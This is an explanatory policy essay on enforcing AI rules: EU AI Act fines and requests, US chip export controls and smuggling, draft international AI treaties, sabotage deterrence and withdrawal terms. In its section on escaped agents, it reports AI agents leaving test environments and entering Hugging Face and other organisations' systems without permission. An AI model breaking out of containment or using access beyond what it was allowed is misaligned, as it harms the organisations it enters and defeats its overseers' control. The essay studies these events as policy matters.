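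A voluntary code of practice, drawn up by 13 independent experts, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those with the most advanced models. A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and that may take more work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

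Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to the European Commission's list of signatories, which includes no major Chinese developer. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

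The AI Act binds Meta even though it refused to sign the code, whereas a state that stays out of a weapons treaty is not bound by its terms. By refusing, Meta has given up only an easier way to prove that it complies with the Act.

Signing is also weak evidence that a company will follow the rules. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed but failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Lighter scrutiny for signatories could protect a company that breaks the rules, much as Kaplow found that membership of many non-proliferation agreements protected states that did so.

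### From a request to a fine

The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to correct a problem, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. One with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. (Practices that the Act bans outright, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, carry higher fines.)

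The same maximum penalty applies to a developer that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation, as Mondaq explains. This is sensible, because a developer with something to hide can't count on a lighter penalty for hiding it. The IAEA's rules serve a similar purpose by letting its Board report a state whose material inspectors can't verify.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

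In some of the requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its release. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with her staff. Avoiding the informal talks therefore seems to have brought a formal demand sooner, but not yet a penalty. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company.

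In October a Commission spokesman said the rules had already made developers hand over information, but declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how many of the 30 companies have since complied.

### The agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. A testing partner had mistakenly given the models real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

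Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews account cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and what the companies had changed. KultureGeek reported that it received their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

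The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, have complained that current rules do not cover testing. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties of developers of advanced models run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Article 55 of the Act supports this reading because it requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

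Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on the question. He regards the Act as product legislation, centred on when something goes on sale. If he is right, the Commission would probably find it easier to defend a fine for poor risk assessment than an order to withdraw a model that nobody could buy. Such an order might also achieve little because, as Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, points out, a developer can say it has shut down one model and is using another.

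The AI Office may also be too small for a long dispute with several developers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

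Even a willing developer can't always give regulators access. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted this could happen again. Chinese companies were in a similar position when their government delayed American end-use checks.

### American objections to the European rules

In 2025 the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The US trade office's annual report on foreign trade barriers has listed the AI Act at least twice, according to the consumer group Public Citizen.

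Most of the American threats concern other European laws. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large digital platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced a trade investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). In October his ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned that European companies could face "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted their American rivals. He also urged Europe to give up its "regulatory mindset" because of the AI race with China (Evans, 2026, *US Ambassador Warns EU Of ‘Devastating’ Retaliation Over Tech Restrictions*).

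The United States cannot veto a fine under the AI Act, but it can make one expensive for Europe. This gives American developers some protection, even if they didn't ask for it. The proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a good test of that protection, because the Commission would have to weigh a serious safety failure against the risk of new tariffs.

### Harm and refusal in American law

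California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Because the case is about harm, OpenAI could lose even if it had answered all of regulators' questions.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such state laws in court.

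The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has so far demanded evidence but not sought penalties. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. It told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. If a company ignores a demand, a court can order it to comply and punish it if it disobeys. To penalise a company for how it built or sold its models, the agency would have to show that the company had treated consumers unfairly or deceived them.

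Penalties for harm and penalties for refusing oversight have different weaknesses. A state can usually sue over harm only after it happens, and must then show that the developer's choices led to the damage. A company that expects such a lawsuit also has a reason to keep fewer records of its doubts. Reporting rules can work before an accident, but a developer can file every report on time and still release a dangerous model. Governments need both kinds of penalty. Reporting rules with small fines will mostly affect companies that already intended to comply.

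### States that refuse to sign

States can refuse to sign AI declarations with almost no consequences. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration supporting "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, and no government penalised them. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the text lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security.

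In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on military AI, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi, but it was voluntary and avoided firm limits, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call it shallow.

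A government's refusal to sign is therefore a poor guide to what it does. Britain refused to sign in Paris, yet its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, which most of the signatories cannot do.

### Export controls on AI chips

China has not joined any agreement that limits how powerful its AI models may be, so it breaks no international promise by building powerful ones. The United States has still restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to slow its military use of AI. Chips are a choke point because their supply depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and the most advanced factories depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

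The rules measure a chip largely by its "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. In October 2023 the United States began to require a licence for data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more, with lower limits for some densely built chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It scored only about 2,368, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

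American policy on these chips has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 as well. By August it had agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same score as the H100 and more memory. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department considers licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under a set limit. The exporter must have the chips tested in the United States and can't send China more than half as many as it sells to American customers. The rule kept China from buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

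China could do little to earn these changes, because the chip controls, unlike the satellite launch licences of the 1990s, came with no list of demands it could meet. It therefore had no reason to accept limits on its models to get the controls lifted. The controls are better understood as an attempt to constrain China than as an attempt to persuade it.

### Smuggling and penalties

A 2025 report by the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales and the chips are small enough to pass through several countries in ordinary freight. Much of the suspected trade passed through Southeast Asia, where the United States had only one export control officer, so it could check few buyers in person.

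In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. The exports in the case were still illegal, because nobody had obtained a licence for them. But a smuggler, or a customs officer in Malaysia, might reasonably wonder how committed the American government still was to stopping such exports.

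Companies that supply the chip industry have faced larger penalties. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In another serious failure, which did not involve smuggling, TSMC made more than two million processor parts for an intermediary, and the parts ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to officials who spoke to CSIS. The export rules have also generally allowed Chinese developers to rent controlled chips in data centres abroad.

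### Have the controls slowed China?

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China's chipmakers have struggled to fill the gap. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sold. The official was defending his own department's policy, but Huawei does lack the Dutch machines that the most advanced factories use.

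The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have had. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips, including ones that the American government was willing to let Nvidia sell. That October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, though he has an interest in blaming the controls. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, long before the controls began, so they probably sped up a policy it would have followed anyway.

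Export controls can slow China's AI companies for years by leaving them short of good chips, while also helping its chipmakers catch up by shielding them from foreign competition. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on how much that delay matters, and people who expect AI to advance very quickly put more value on even a short delay.

### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls restrict what a developer can train and how many users it can serve, but they can't restrict a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then copy the model, change it and run it without the developer's help.

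The best of these open-weight models are now Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These small gaps suggest the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. The gaps don't measure how close those developers would have come with unlimited chips, or how many more people they could have served.

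American companies use the Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users and called the trend a security risk, according to The Record. They proposed banning the models from federal contract work. A ban would give federal contractors a reason to switch, but it would not remove copies of the models from servers abroad.

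## How would an international AI agreement deal with states that refuse?

No treaty limits how powerful an AI model may be, but researchers have drafted several. Their proposed responses to a state that stays out, cheats or leaves range from restricting trade to launching air strikes. Most of the drafts rely on controlling chips, because governments can count and withhold them more easily than software or ideas.

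### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. Their treaty would ban research that makes training more efficient, as well as training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the training limit.

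Members would not supply AI chips or chipmaking machines to states that stayed out, and could also stop them from renting chips in members' data centres. If any state still worked towards superintelligence, members would normally start with diplomacy, trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

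A member could attack alone, on "credible evidence", and the treaty's Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. This avoids the delays that have weakened the IAEA, but it makes mistaken attacks more likely. The treaty would also treat any unauthorised work above the limits as aimed at superintelligence, which raises the risk of punishing the innocent and so weakens the incentive to comply. A state outside the treaty would not have agreed to tolerate an attack. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

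The treaty would be hardest to enforce against the two countries leading it, the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. Challenge inspections would need the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, challenge inspections go ahead unless members vote to stop them. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by giving both governments all the monitoring data and expecting each to keep spying on the other. But if one caught the other cheating, it could do little except stop complying itself or attack a nuclear power.

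Scher and colleagues say one incentive to join is that members could own and make chips without fear of attack. The strikes on Iran in June 2025, when it was still admitting inspectors, make that promise harder to believe.

### Certified countries and locked chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions instead of force. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators met minimum safety standards. Certified countries would refuse imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell advanced chips to such countries. National regulators would still oversee companies, so no international inspector would need to see a developer's secrets. The proposal is modeled on the international bodies that regulate aviation and shipping and combat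 money laundering.

Certification could also require a country to write these trade bans into its own law. Governments usually need to act together to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave that to others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so the penalty would apply unless governments agreed to withhold it. No patron state could veto the penalty, just as none can veto the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions.

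The penalty for refusing would depend on which states joined first. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, suggests starting with a few major countries. If those included the United States and China, most other countries would find it very costly to stay out. If either refused, members that penalised it would lose access to some of the world's best AI. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model had helped to design a car or write a program, especially if the maker had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers. The plan excludes AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a risky project into its defence ministry.

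*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a narrower proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny non-members only the most advanced chips and be paired with an international monitoring agency. Like the NPT, such agreements could offer members something in return. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology and to monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. These benefits would probably attract many countries that have no frontier developers and would give up little by joining. As with the NPT, their membership would be little evidence that the agreement could restrain a country with frontier developers.

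Other proposals would build the penalty into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an international body could revoke a violator's licence to use its chips, or that chips could switch themselves off after a set number of calculations. Such a lock could take effect within hours, without a Security Council vote. But it would work only on chips that had it, and Scher and colleagues warn that owners could probably bypass the security on current chips. Governments would also hesitate to buy chips that a rival could switch off, which would give them another reason to make their own.

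*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a milder version, in which the chips only report whether their owner is following the rules. Members would respond to a breach by other means, probably including ceasing to comply themselves. The threat to stop complying is the same one used in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it has the same weakness, because carrying it out would also expose the punishing states to the dangers the agreement was meant to prevent.

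### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals may restrain each other even without a treaty. The only country with superintelligence could dominate all the others, so the paper predicts that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to strikes on data centres or other targets. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

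David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that rivals could not see this trigger clearly enough, because AI takes over research gradually and there may be no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that threats of sabotage could force a rival to accept inspections, but a government might need those inspections to know when a threat was justified. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on developing AI.

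Poor visibility could also lead to an attack on the wrong target. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China buying chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking them for part of a superintelligence project. States could also overlook a rival's real progress. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that owed much of its low cost to better algorithms, which are harder to observe than data centres.

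*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the American think tank RAND, raises a more basic objection. A country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well try to finish the project. Iklé saw this weakness in responses that only cancel a violator's gain.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research and warn its rivals. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. They add that vague threats can work, since the United States has never said exactly how damaging a cyberattack must be to provoke nuclear retaliation. They also argue that false alarms and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence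 dangerous, with or without MAIM.

That last point is fair, but it doesn't show that open threats would make the race safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protected their projects well against spies and hackers, rivals would be left with only missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The strikes on Iran damaged its plants, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor its uranium. And Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

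Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to respond, but they would also have to give up some useful AI.

### How quickly should a member be able to leave?

A long notice period gives the other members time to react when a state leaves, but it could also keep members bound while an outsider overtakes them. Finke considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China, with some less capable states outside. One of these outsiders gets enough chips to match the agreement's training limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. If the outsider needed only four months, members who gave 12 months' notice when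 construction began would remain bound for eight months after it finished. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice.

Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to wait the full 12 months and to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms go well beyond anything governments have agreed for states that leave the NPT. A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, and Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. They suggest that members could install switches to shut off each other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries.

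The disagreement about how much notice a member must give before withdrawing comes largely from different assumptions about states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect members to keep chips from these states or stop their projects, so a member should rarely need to leave quickly. Finke assumes that members may be unable to prevent or predict an outside state's growth. If Finke is right, requiring a year's notice could make the agreement too risky to join. But four months would give the remaining members little time to respond to a member that was leaving to get ahead of them. After finding Iran in noncompliance in 2005, the IAEA Board took more than four months just to refer it to the UN Security Council.

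Finke also proposes that the limits last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax them. This would give a member that disliked the limits some reason to wait.

### How AI differs from nuclear and chemical weapons

The older regimes are a useful guide to AI only where the technologies are alike.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
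|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the input | Uranium leaves traces, but states can hide enrichment plants | Weapons plants resemble ordinary chemical plants | Large data centres are easy to find; small ones and better algorithms are not |
| Suppliers | A few dozen exporting states | Many companies in many countries | Very few makers of the best chips and chipmaking machines |
| Time from breach to advantage | Usually years, but much less with a stock of highly enriched uranium | Often shorter, for a smaller military advantage | Possibly months |
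| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own nuclear material | Every weapon needs its own chemicals | Copying a model costs almost nothing |
| Who runs the leading projects | Governments | Governments, often with private suppliers | Mostly private companies |

Because large data centres are visible, governments can more easily agree on who broke the rules, which makes sanctions and damage to reputation more effective. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Even at a known site, inspectors would have to work out whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

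Research on algorithms is much harder to detect, so an agreement would have to rely more on professional norms to limit it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for such norms to reach most of them. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out some of the most dangerous experiments in combining DNA. AI researchers would have to give up much more, because the proposed ban covers most of what their employers pay them to do.

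Sanctions are stronger for AI than they were for chemical weapons because so few companies supply advanced chips and the equipment to make them. ASML has a monopoly on the key machines, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A small country would struggle to replace these suppliers, so it would also have more reason to protect its reputation with their governments. China is less vulnerable because it has begun to make its own AI chips. The concentration of suppliers does little to strengthen norms, because a government that can't get chips may still see nothing wrong with using them.

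Rapid AI progress weakens sanctions, norms and reputation as ways to enforce an agreement. Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, and by then a violator might have what it wanted. The norms against gas and nuclear weapons developed over decades, partly in response to their use, and there may not be that much time with AI. Reputation matters only to a government that expects to need partners later. Finke thinks reputation would be the main reason for great powers to keep an AI agreement if they could not switch off each other's chips. A good reputation would be especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with those without it, but nobody knows whether they would.

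The ease of copying AI models weakens sanctions and norms in particular. A government can punish a company for publishing a dangerous model, but it can't recall the copies. One developer that rejects a norm can supply everyone else, whereas a country that builds a bomb doesn't arm other countries by doing so. Concern for reputation may not stop developers from publishing either, since Chinese developers have won American customers by giving models away. But copying also reduces the reward for cheating. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI capabilities will spread so quickly that a temporary lead will bring little lasting benefit.

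Sanctions and a bad reputation can hurt a private company more than they would hurt a secret state laboratory, because a company needs customers, investors and foreign suppliers. The American ban on sales to ZTE is one example. But governments also protect their companies, as the United States did when it made threats over European technology rules. Norms may also be weaker in AI than they were in the chemical industry, because few chemical companies still made the product whose ban the industry supported, while AI developers would have to give up the product they are competing to build.

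### How long could chip controls hold back an outsider?

Suppose that a coalition stops improving its AI and a country outside it has 10 per cent as much computing power. Better algorithms let the outsider train an equally capable model with less computing each year. If s is its share of the coalition's computing power and g is the yearly improvement in algorithms, it matches the coalition's starting capability after t years, when

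s × g^t = 1, so t = ln(1/s) / ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an outsider with a 10 per cent share catches up in ln 10 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months, without buying more chips. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which lengthens the time to about 25 months. The table shows how the result changes with the outsider's share and the speed of progress.

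| Outsider's share of computing power | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year | Twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 15 months | 25 months | 40 months |
| 1 per cent | 31 months | 50 months | 80 months |

These figures assume that the coalition's models and the outsider's computing power stay constant. They also assume that both sides devote the same share of their computing power to their largest training run, and they ignore the time that run takes. The calculation includes only computing power and algorithms, not data or skilled staff, and assumes that new algorithms help a small developer as much as a large one.

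The least certain assumption is that the outsider's algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Much of the recent progress came from companies in countries that would presumably be in the coalition. If they stopped their research or kept it secret, the outsider would have to make its own discoveries and would probably take longer. If it could steal a finished model, it wouldn't need to wait. If the coalition kept improving its algorithms just as fast, the outsider would stay about 15 months behind.

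The example shows why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, work that needs 16 H100s today would need fewer than three after a year and less than half of one after two. Inspectors would soon have to look for ordinary computers. A ban on research would be harder to verify than limits on chips and would intrude much more on people's lives, but without one the chip limits would stop working within a few years.

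Enforcement would also have to be much faster than it was against Iran. More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's enrichment plant and the first UN sanctions. On that timetable, an outsider with 10 per cent of the coalition's computing power, as in the example, would catch up about three years before sanctions began.

### Preparing for AI that no one can stop

Some researchers would put less effort into stopping other countries and more into withstanding what their AI might do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

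Resilience has a clear advantage when states refuse to cooperate, because a government can strengthen its own hospitals, power grid and computer networks without anyone else's consent. This work requires no international inspections, and a refusing state's patron cannot veto it. A repaired security flaw gives the same protection whether the attacker's model came from a member of an agreement, an outsider or a free download.

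It can also make cheating less attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), blames the all-out race largely on the belief that the first country to build human-level AI will gain a lasting advantage. It proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also written for RAND, by Jackson (2026), argues that a country that comes second could still overtake the winner if it handles accidents and disruption better. If governments believed this, they would expect to gain less from breaking an agreement, and a smaller penalty could deter them.

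Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have new tools before everyone has repaired their systems. They also think a superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. The argument about biological weapons is strong, and the one about unknown weapons is harder to assess, but resilience would be a poor substitute for prevention if a single failure could be fatal.

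The two approaches can work together, since denying chips to an outsider gives others time to prepare. In the example, cutting the outsider's share of computing power from 10 per cent to 1 per cent gains about 15 months. That is enough time to repair many computer systems, but probably not to make a country safe from engineered diseases.

### Do the rivals want restraint?

All the treaty proposals assume that the leading countries would rather stop together than race. RAND describes a study of whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races for fear that the other will, or whether both could decide that the dangers of racing outweigh the benefits of winning. The answer determines how much an agreement would have to rely on penalties.

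The payoffs from the earlier model show the difference. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 5 if it alone races and wins, so it is tempted to cheat. Now suppose that the winner might lose control of its AI, for a payoff of −10. If a country puts the chance of this at c, racing alone is worth 5 − 15c on average, which is less than 3 if c is above about 13 per cent. A government that put the risk above that level would hold back as long as it was confident that its rival was doing the same, so inspections would matter more than punishment. At 10 per cent, it would still prefer to cheat. The numbers are invented, but they show that two governments under the same treaty could have quite different incentives to cheat because they disagree about the risk of losing control.

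In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks restraint is possible and proposes combining it with assurances and resilience rather than threatening preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Another obstacle, according to Abecassis, is that neither Washington nor Beijing seems willing to accept second place. He and his co-authors acknowledged in their 2025 proposal that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.
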